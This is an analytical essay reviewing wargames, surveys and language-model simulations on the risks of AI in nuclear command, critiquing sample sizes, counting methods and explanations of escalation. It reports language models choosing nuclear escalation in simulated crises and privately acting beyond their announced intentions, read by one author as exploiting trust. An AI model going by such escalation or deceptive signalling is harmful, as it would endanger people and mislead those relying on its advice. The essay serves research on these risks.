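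To estimate the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch, an analyst needs to know what share of machine errors commanders would accept. The error rates from the cadets and the thesis can't be applied directly, because they come from individuals working alone on short tasks, whereas nuclear warning officers confer with one another. Wargames are better suited to studying group decisions. The experiments are more useful for choosing which mechanisms to test in trained crews, such as the effect of seeing a system fail.

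## Running wargames with human players

The cadets and survey respondents chose alone, in a few minutes, and their choices had no consequences. In a real crisis, advisers argue with one another, the rival responds, and each decision limits the next. Wargames reproduce some of this. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, count an exercise as a wargame only if it immerses its players in a scenario and makes outcomes depend on their choices.

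A group can reverse one player's decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that a player acting as head of state pushed for a nuclear strike until the rest of the cabinet overruled and impeached them. In a survey, that player's answer would have counted as one recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

### Teaching, exploring and testing

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes three uses of wargames. A teaching game makes an idea such as deterrence vivid to students or officers. An exploratory game gives officials and specialists a problem to find out what information they need and what they disagree about. An analytic game collects data to answer a specific question, such as whether AI advice makes players more likely to escalate.

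People often treat the results of exploratory games as if they came from analytic ones. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that the game contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The new policy may well have been wiser, but one game shows only that one group of players lost control, not how often other groups would.

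In many traditional games, a team of organisers decides what happens after each move, so its opinions affect the result. Sponsors can have opinions too, and according to PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution education site, organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause.

A wargame becomes an experiment when its organisers assign players at random to versions that differ in one respect, keep the rules the same, run the game many times, and record every choice in a form they can count. These controls also restrict the game. For example, a rival that has to behave identically in every game can't respond to what the players do.

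### The CSIS games

CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was threatening a small ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple State had AI but not how extensively it used it. Both groups otherwise had the same information.

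In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. In the second, Purple State fired cruise missiles at two of the ally's bases, killing four of Green State's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green State's own satellites, warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. Players chose a military response each time and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. Purple State followed a script in which it escalated regardless of what the players did.

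The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose in the first round, how forceful those responses were, which part of Purple State's military network they attacked, or how they rated the nuclear risk in either later round. CSIS concluded that its findings contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The one exception was in the third round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple State's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses. They argued that hitting harder would end the crisis sooner.

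### What 29 players can show

How much these null results mean depends on the study's statistical power. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study with *n* players in each group has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two group averages only if the difference is at least about 2.8 × *σ* × √(2/*n*), where *σ* is the standard deviation within each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 percent. For a yes-or-no choice that about half the players make, *σ* is 0.5.

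| Players or teams in each group | Smallest detectable difference in an average | Smallest detectable difference in a yes-or-no choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.0 standard deviation | 51 percentage points |
| 30 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 14 |

With about 15 players in each group, CSIS could reliably detect a change from 25 to 75 percent in the share of players choosing an option, but would probably have missed a change from 40 to 60 percent. A difference of half a standard deviation, which most social scientists would consider substantial, would have been statistically significant only about 28 percent of the time.

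Suppose the ratings of nuclear risk had a standard deviation of one point and the two groups gave the same average rating. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between their averages would still run from about -0.75 to 0.75 points. One point on the scale separated a limited nuclear attack from a large-scale attack on nuclear forces.

Even this is probably too generous, because it treats the 29 players as independent. They discussed the crisis in groups, in separate rooms, and one persuasive person can influence a whole group. If each group had about seven players, and a fifth of the variation in answers came from differences between groups, the 29 players would provide about as much information as 13 independent players.

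The small sample and the number of comparisons also make the one significant result less convincing. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowing about a rival's AI had no effect, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in six such tests would be 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 percent. A study this small can reach significance only when the measured difference is very large, so the true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than the estimate.

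The same caution applies to a pattern that CSIS noticed in the first round. Responses of medium force made up 36 percent of choices among players who knew the extent of Purple State's AI and 60 percent among those who did not. CSIS suggests that the players who did not know were probing an unfamiliar opponent. This explanation is reasonable to test in another game, but CSIS noticed the pattern when looking across six levels of force, after finding no difference in the average.

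The main limitation, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the game varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. No player used AI, and both groups faced a rival that had it. Purple State followed a script, so its AI couldn't misread a signal. The games therefore provide no evidence about automation bias or about whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous.

The wargames test a narrower claim, that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive. The evidence for this is inconclusive. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and a version in which the rival has no AI. Its statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes far beyond what the games could show.

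### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much larger experiment on a different technology. Their experiment is probably the best existing model for a game about AI in nuclear command, because it varied a weakness in the command system and had enough teams to detect large effects.

The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. They played in 12 sessions, at locations including the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent were American, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

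The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned they had a "vulnerability", meaning the rival had such a weapon against them. The rest had both or neither. Each team wrote a plan for a limited crisis, and most then wrote another for a crisis in which the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

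| Condition | Nuclear forces on alert, limited crisis | Nuclear weapons used, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | None |

Many scholars had predicted that a state that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons would be tempted to use them early. In this game, only teams that could disable the rival's nuclear weapons used their own. Based on the percentages, about nine of the roughly 57 teams with this exploit did so. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of teams that had it would be roughly 1 in 700.

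The other results are less certain. Team members decided together, so the unit of analysis is the team, and 580 players provide only about 29 observations per condition. By the 3/*n* rule, no nuclear use in 29 teams is compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent. In the limited crisis, the difference in nuclear alerts between teams with and without an exploit is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

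Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggression to overconfidence in the cyber weapon. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the handout told teams that the exploit had "a high probability of success", and teams that believed it were not necessarily overconfident. A better sign of overconfidence is that just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the severe crisis.

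The most relevant finding for AI is that some teams responded to a vulnerability by handing launch authority to junior commanders or to machines. One team planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate automatically. This fits the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that states with insecure arsenals will accept riskier automation. But players in a game can announce an automated system without having to build it, test it or live with it afterwards.

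The teams also had no live opponent and didn't learn the results of their plans. This made the teams easy to compare, but it removed the consequences that are supposed to distinguish a game from a survey.

### SIGNAL and a survey that disagreed

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, moved the game online so that players' choices would still have consequences. In SIGNAL, three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for resources, towns and territory on a map of hexagons over five rounds. The rules determine the result of every move, so the game needs no referee, and the software records everything.

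The experiment tested whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or disable electronics, make nuclear use more likely. It had 1,275 players in 425 games. In 209 games the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they had tailored ones as well.

Tailored weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. The published model implies that they did so in about 73 percent of games in each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for games with tailored weapons is roughly 64 to 81 percent. This null result is much more informative than CSIS's because it rules out very large effects, but the study could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points.

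Reddie and Goldblum put the same question to 208 people in a survey, using scenarios modelled on the game. The share who recommended some form of nuclear use rose from about 33 percent without tailored weapons to 64 percent with them. The difference between the survey and game results is too large to be due to chance.

Part of the survey effect may come from the response format. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top choice, the increase was no longer significant. In the game, using a weapon had drawbacks and opponents could retaliate. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys about AI that let respondents recommend an attack without facing a response.

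Players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of games, but this probably reflects the game's design more than how leaders think. Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could attack then without fear of retaliation. Leaving out that round raised the estimated effect of tailored weapons on the odds of nuclear use from 2 to 24 percent, though the effect was still not statistically significant. High-yield weapons also destroyed hexagons on a map, six at a time, so players were unlikely to have moral qualms about using them. In Schneider and colleagues' severe crisis, only 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons.

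Summaries of the experiment can blur the difference between its survey and its game. In their 2023 article on wargaming, Goldblum and Reddie write that SIGNAL gave "some support" to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. They do not mention that the significant evidence came from the survey and that the game showed no significant effect.

### An exercise about AI in nuclear command

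None of those three games asked players to rely on AI. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology that came closer. Players advised a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. Over six stages, they considered whether to put AI into nuclear command, how to respond when a rival did the same, and what to do when AI merged their intelligence, advised them, came under attack and helped choose targets. Participants in the wider project included senior American officials and AI safety researchers.

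Players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines. They readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some wanted to leave the AI systems running during the crisis to see how accurate they were, without acting on their output. Others pointed out that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

This is useful evidence about what officials would ask before trusting such a system, including where its data came from and whether an enemy could have tampered with the data. It is weak evidence of algorithm aversion because the exercise had no comparison group and, as Rautenbach notes, was not an experimental wargame. Wehsener and colleagues also don't report the number of players or measure the gap in confidence, which they suggest as a subject for further study.

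The setting probably also encouraged doubt, because the project was about the risks of AI and brought in AI researchers who questioned whether the systems in the scenario were realistic. Wehsener and colleagues think that a group of policymakers without technical training would have produced very different results. Players were also judging a description of software rather than a system they had used, as were most participants in the survey experiments.

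### Do players behave like leaders?

Wargamers disagree about what such results prove. *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science* by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, promoted a more experimental kind of wargaming. *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a 2019 letter to the same journal by Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, objected to counting outcomes from players who don't represent the people who would make the decisions. On this view, a thousand games among online volunteers may measure the volunteers' behavior very precisely without showing how real decision-makers would act.

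Reddie and Goldblum later answered with data from SIGNAL. They found that nuclear use differed only negligibly with the number of players who had worked in national security, had a degree or knew about nuclear issues. This answer is weaker than it looks, because having worked in national security is very different from having advised a president, and because their own results include an exception. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 percent, a statistically significant effect.

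Lin-Greenberg and colleagues defend wargames as realistic. According to Tecott's summary in *Article Review 157* (2022), they argue that games are more immersive than other methods, that expert players resemble decision-makers more than survey respondents do, that players interact as real officials would, and that players have to face the results of their choices. Few games have all these advantages. The CSIS game had expert players but a scripted rival, the game run by Schneider and colleagues had cabinets but no opponent, and SIGNAL had live opponents but mostly ordinary players deciding alone.

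Tecott accepts that games may be more realistic than surveys but doubts that they are realistic enough. No game can make players feel responsible for millions of deaths, and behaviour in one imagined crisis may not carry over to another. Tecott also questions Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' advice to use games to explain behaviour but not to predict it. If a game shows why people escalate, it should also improve predictions of when they will, at least as probabilities. That seems right, so defenders of wargames still face the question of external validity even if they give up prediction.

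The letter's objection is strongest against the raw frequency of nuclear use, so neither 73 percent nor 9 percent should be read as a real probability. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, because both groups share the same artificial setting. If points and a map make everyone more aggressive, a difference between players with and without a new weapon may still be real. But the setting can also hide an effect. If nearly everyone attacks anyway, AI advice that encourages attack can't raise the rate of attack much.

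League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong, unrealistic bias toward action. They also find that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate statistics, controls for bias or sufficient baseline runs.

In an earlier essay in War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued that wargaming is a method for studying how humans think, and that games between language models reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about the models than about people, but still want to use models as players, partly because models can run hundreds of games in hours.

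## Testing language models in simulated crises

Small samples are easier to avoid when the players are language models. Interpreting the results is the harder problem. If models use nuclear weapons in a game, the cause could be the models themselves, their training texts, or the rules of the game.

### Two early tests

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation chose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another model summarised the consequences. Five models played ten simulations each in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

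The researchers scored every action by its severity, giving 60 points to a nuclear action, 12 to a non-violent escalation and −2 to a conciliatory step. Average scores ended higher than they began for every model in every scenario, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's average rose the most, from 10.2 to 26.0 in the scenario with no incident. This is a 156 percent increase, although the paper reports it as 256 percent.

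In that scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation, about 0.2 percent of the hundreds of actions that the eight nations took over 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for an attack.

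Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The players advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game had no nuclear options.

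Each model simulated whole teams of players in 80 games. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means there was no statistically significant difference in how often the experts and the model chose an action. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 26 percentage points or more for an action that half the teams chose. Some of the matches may therefore hide substantial differences.

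In the same study, describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what any model did, though teams of real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably behave very differently. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss their options. When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often.

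Later authors have overstated the comparison. *AI Arms and Influence* describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated a discussion before choosing, their overall aggressiveness was close to that of the experts.

### Payne's tournament

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

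Every turn had the same steps.

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action that could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once, so neither model could react to the other's choice that turn.
5. The program shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further. It also sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps worse.

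These accidents had a probability of 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that suffered one knew it was an accident.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number, which the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All-out conventional war was 100, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, and a limited nuclear strike was 450. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

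GPT-5.2's highest action per game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If the deadline had no effect, a difference in results at least that large would still occur about 6 percent of the time, so the change in its actions is better evidence than the change in its results. As Payne acknowledges, even the change in actions may not be due to the deadline, because the two kinds of game used different scenarios.

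The game reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower steps (950 and 725), and an accident raised each to strategic nuclear war. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. This shows how two AI systems might misread each other, but a rival government, unlike the models, could ask questions and check other sources.

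Payne also reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. This is true only if those terms cover just the eight steps below zero, which the models never used. They chose step zero 45 times, and most people would call that a withdrawal because it returned all their forces to their positions before the crisis.

### What the 95 percent counts

The best-known result is that 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21, involved nuclear weapons in some way. One passage in the paper gives this figure as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats. Another gives it as the share that "saw tactical nuclear use (450+)".

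The second description is too strong. Besides real strikes, the band from 450 upwards includes step 850, a threat against major cities, and step 950, a final warning. A model that jumped from conventional war to 850 would count as having used a nuclear weapon without firing one. An appendix mentions three occasions when a state threatened a strategic strike without anyone having crossed the nuclear threshold. If those occurred in three separate games and nobody later fired a nuclear weapon in any of them, then nuclear weapons would actually have been used in 17 games, or 81 percent.

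Accidents may also have raised the number of games with nuclear use. The table of results for each model includes GPT-5.2's two accidental nuclear wars, so it evidently counts events the model didn't choose. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a limited strike. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, so some may have involved nuclear use only because of an accident. The paper doesn't give a figure for deliberate use alone, but Payne has published the full results needed to calculate it.

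In 20 of 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, a range that includes some threats and possibly some accidents. League and Dawson cite the figure simply as tactical nuclear use. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report tactical use in 95 percent of games and nuclear signalling by at least one side in the same share. Payne counted such signalling in every game.

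### A benchmark of single decisions

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

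One scenario describes a conventional war in which China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model, acting as an adviser, recommends one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The program shuffles the options each time, since models can favour an answer because of its position in the list.

| Result in the escalation scenarios | Figure |
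|---|---|
| Answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike, by model | 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) |
| Answers that chose a nuclear strike, by model | 0 (Claude) to 1.9 percent (Gemini) |
| Prompts on which all five answers agreed | 43 percent |
| Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | 24 percent |
| Nuclear answers with North Korea deciding | 31 percent |
| Nuclear answers with the United States deciding | 10 percent |

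Random choice would select a nuclear option 40 percent of the time, and every model selected one less often. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how experts would have answered. Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group and did not treat any answer as correct.

That also makes the difference between countries hard to interpret. North Korea's law provides for an automatic nuclear strike in some circumstances, so a model that recommends nuclear threats more often for North Korea may be reflecting the country's actual policy, or it may be repeating how English-language texts describe the country. Claude was the exception among the eight models, choosing nuclear options slightly more often for Pakistan and France than for North Korea.

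Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not necessarily show it on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A government that tested a model only on crises might therefore misjudge what it would advise on a treaty. Almost every answer from every model advised against building a first nuclear weapon.

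The researchers have released their data, which matters because Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Rivera and colleagues had named it among the companies developing military decision systems based on language models. The data are also worth checking for mistakes, because a sample non-proliferation scenario in the paper labels a military attack "no intervention" and taking no action "high intervention". This may be only a printing error, and it does not affect the escalation results.

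### Repetition, wording and language

The agreement figure of 43 percent makes the responses seem less consistent than they were. A model that gives its usual answer to a prompt 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time (0.85^5), so it can fail this test on more than half of the prompts. Some of the disagreement was also between similar options, such as threatening conventional force and using it.

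The more worrying figure is the 24 percent of prompts on which a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

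Adding sentences to the prompt had less effect than changing the country. The researchers told the models that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Shrivastava and colleagues, which found that rewording a military crisis or just running it again could change models' decisions.

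The language of the prompt may matter more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent tested whether cultural associations in a language could strengthen a model's restraint. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This was surprising because earlier research had found that switching away from English could bypass a model's safety training. The benchmark used only English, so its results may not apply to a system that Chinese or Russian officers would use in their own languages.

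Too little repetition is a particular problem in Payne's tournament. Each pair of models played only six games, spread over several scenarios, so the same two models seldom met twice in the same crisis. Some of what looks like a model's personality in a particular crisis could come from a single unusual game.

### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

Nuclear weapons seem to feature in 95 percent of the results in one study and less than 2 percent in the other. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted a game if either side reached the nuclear band even once, whereas the benchmark counted each answer separately.

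Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent chance *q* of reaching the nuclear band, the share of games that reached it would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^31. That share would be 47 percent if *q* were 2 percent, and 96 percent if *q* were 10 percent. Choices within a game are not independent in practice, but the formula shows how a fairly rare choice can appear in almost every game.

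Payne's counts suggest that roughly 5 to 11 percent of single choices reached the band, which is still higher than in the benchmark but far below 95 percent. Models reached the band in 32 of their 42 appearances, so at least 32 of the 658 choices did. The appendix lists 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, and final turns could have added at most 42 more, for a maximum of 70.

Even these figures measure different things. Payne's band includes threats against cities, which the benchmark counts as threats, not strikes. His models played leaders who could win or lose, in crises that their own earlier moves had often made worse. The benchmark's models played advisers who had made no earlier moves in the scenario and never faced the consequences of their advice.

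GPT-5.2 is the only model tested in both studies. It recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, but reached the nuclear band in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. It can look extremely cautious or extremely reckless depending on the test, so neither figure describes how it would behave in a real planning system.

### Three explanations of escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models, because they behaved differently under the same rules. The benchmark supports this, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers in the escalation scenarios.

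Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's caution came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people judge to be helpful and harmless. On this view, the training gave the model a tendency to avoid escalation, but a deadline and the prospect of certain defeat overcame that tendency. Panda and Reddie describe the hypothesis almost in reverse, as the claim that this training gives models a tendency to escalate.

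Panda and Reddie emphasize the texts that models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats but miss these private doubts. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar bias two years earlier and said it needed testing.

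This explanation is plausible for a tendency that all models share, but it accounts less well for the large differences between them, since developers probably train them on many of the same texts. Both explanations could also be right. The version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions often and the finished version never did, as one would expect if models learn to escalate from the texts and later training suppresses it. But the unfinished version was also bad at following instructions, so some of its attacks may have been nearly random.

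League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of how the wargame is designed. In their own wargame, models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the countries set their own aims, the models avoided war, and they did so again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its terms.

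The result is suggestive, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If they ran a version three times and every game stayed peaceful, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63 percent. They also note that, unlike in Payne's game, their models started without set goals and could describe any move instead of picking from a menu. They do not know which difference mattered.

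Payne's rules further support their suspicion. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities earned much less territory until one side had used nuclear weapons. The models did not need to know the formula, because they could see from earlier turns what had worked. A model that never makes concessions in such a game may simply be playing well.

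Some instructions went further. One scenario warned of an imminent enemy attack and told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another acknowledged the nuclear taboo, the widely held belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, but added that "all options must be considered" when a nation faces destruction. Payne concludes that the taboo did little to restrain the models. Their behaviour in these two scenarios is weak evidence for that, because the instructions discouraged restraint.

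The rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, however. Claude responded sceptically to the warning of an imminent attack and opened with the most conciliatory step any model used in the tournament. In the same scenario, against a different opponent, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose using one version of one model in one scenario, and varying whether the game has a set goal and which of two methods the model uses to choose its moves. With 100 games for each of the four combinations, researchers could compare 200 games that had a set goal with 200 that did not, and would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in nuclear use.

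Separating all three explanations would take two more comparisons.

| What the researchers vary | What would count as support |
|---|---|
| An order to win, in otherwise identical games | For the game's goals: nuclear use rises sharply with the order |
| A menu of moves or free choice | For the game's format: nuclear use is higher with the menu |
| The model, in the same set of games | For the model: large differences remain whatever the goals and format |
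| Extra training for two copies of one model, on texts about coercion or on texts about ending wars | For the training texts: the copy trained on coercion escalates more |

The last comparison requires a model whose developer has released its weights, so that researchers can train it further. This comparison would show that such texts can cause escalation, but not how much they contributed to the behaviour of GPT-5.2 or Claude, whose developers have not published their training data.

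Researchers should turn off random accidents in the game, or report them separately from deliberate choices. The rules should not automatically reward escalation, and the main measure should be the first actual nuclear strike. When models describe their moves freely, the people who classify those moves should not know which version of the game they came from. Otherwise, someone who expects models to escalate when ordered to win might classify an ambiguous move as an attack.

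If goals turn out to be the main cause, the problem could still do harm, because military staff who use a language model will give it goals and may well ask it how to prevail in a dispute. The remedy would then have more to do with how staff word their questions and check the answers than with which model they choose.

### Evidence about crises or about models

Payne argues that games played by language models could add to the evidence on nuclear crises themselves. Models can play thousands of games, and researchers can test how stable a deterrence arrangement is without waiting for real crises. Payne says researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning resembles human reasoning and where it does not.

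That condition is very hard to meet. Nobody has records of leaders deciding whether to continue a nuclear war, so researchers have nothing to compare the models with at the highest levels of escalation. They can compare them with people in wargames, but those players are only substitutes for leaders. The one direct comparison discussed here, by Lamparth and colleagues, used models that are now old. It found that the models could not reproduce the effect of players' personalities or the arguments within a team, which are among the main reasons to run a wargame with people.

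Running more games would not solve this because, as League and Dawson point out, every run of a model has the same biases. A thousand runs would measure that model very precisely without showing how much it differs from anything else. Their tests also suggest that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

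Payne's fictional leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, so the models in the nuclear games could have been copying accounts of the Cold War. Payne replies that models copying the Cold War would have been careful, since its crises ended without nuclear use. This is a reasonable argument against copying from historical events, but the models could still have copied from the books on strategy that Panda and Reddie describe.

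The models' explanations of their own choices have similar limits. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it fluent and some apparently cunning. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went beyond its announcements 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it, but a model that reacted more strongly as its position worsened could produce the same pattern. Researchers could alter the written reasoning before the final step to see whether the chosen action changes.

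Panda and Reddie are right that, for now, these games are evidence only about models. A model's willingness to fire in a simulated crisis is not evidence that a president would fire. The games can still suggest ideas to test on people, and they can expose a rule that distorts play before anyone recruits expensive human players.

Data on models are also useful in themselves if governments use models to prepare options. These tests can't show how much the models' recommendations would influence the officers who read them. A working system would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change its answers.

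### Which models the results describe

The findings apply to the model versions the researchers tested. Rivera and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. When Payne's paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark, which was run between July and October 2026, includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models.

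The tests in these studies differ too much to establish a trend. Claude Sonnet 4 reached Payne's nuclear band in 86 percent of its appearances, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended a nuclear strike in nearly 30,000 benchmark answers. The newer version might be more restrained, but the older one might have done just as well on the benchmark.

Running both versions on the same test would settle that question, and this is fairly easy because the benchmark's scenarios are public. But developers may include those scenarios in the training data of future models, intentionally or not, and a model that has already seen them could respond to them more carefully than it would to an unfamiliar crisis. Later tests will therefore need some scenarios that researchers keep private.

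## Designing the studies and disclosures that are missing

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a new language model. Most of the other missing evidence about AI in nuclear command requires officers' time, government software or secret records, so somebody in authority has to decide it is worth collecting. Attendees at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

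### What would change a sceptic's mind

The table below covers the six claims that dominate the debate. Testing the claim that language models escalate requires the separate experiment on goals, format and training texts.

| Claim | Evidence that would move a reasonable sceptic | Who could produce it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves leaders less time | Timed exercises against the same simulated attack, with and without AI on each side | Strategic Command and its counterparts abroad | Leaders confer for as long or longer when both sides have AI |
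| Officers accept the machine's errors | A randomised trial on trained crews, with planted errors | Defence ministries working with universities | Crews with the tool confirm no more false alarms, in a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful rise |
| AI threatens second-strike forces | Trials in which a navy tries to track its own submarines, and records of how rivals reacted to advances in tracking | Navies, intelligence agencies, later historians | Trackers keep losing the submarines, and rivals leave their forces and plans alone |
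| States misread AI-driven actions | Games between live teams that must judge what the other side intended | Universities and think tanks | Teams judge intent equally well whether a person or an AI chose the action |
| Automated retaliation makes threats credible | Games in which players must decide whether the automation is real | Universities, with serving or former officials | Players are no more likely to back down than when a leader makes the threat |
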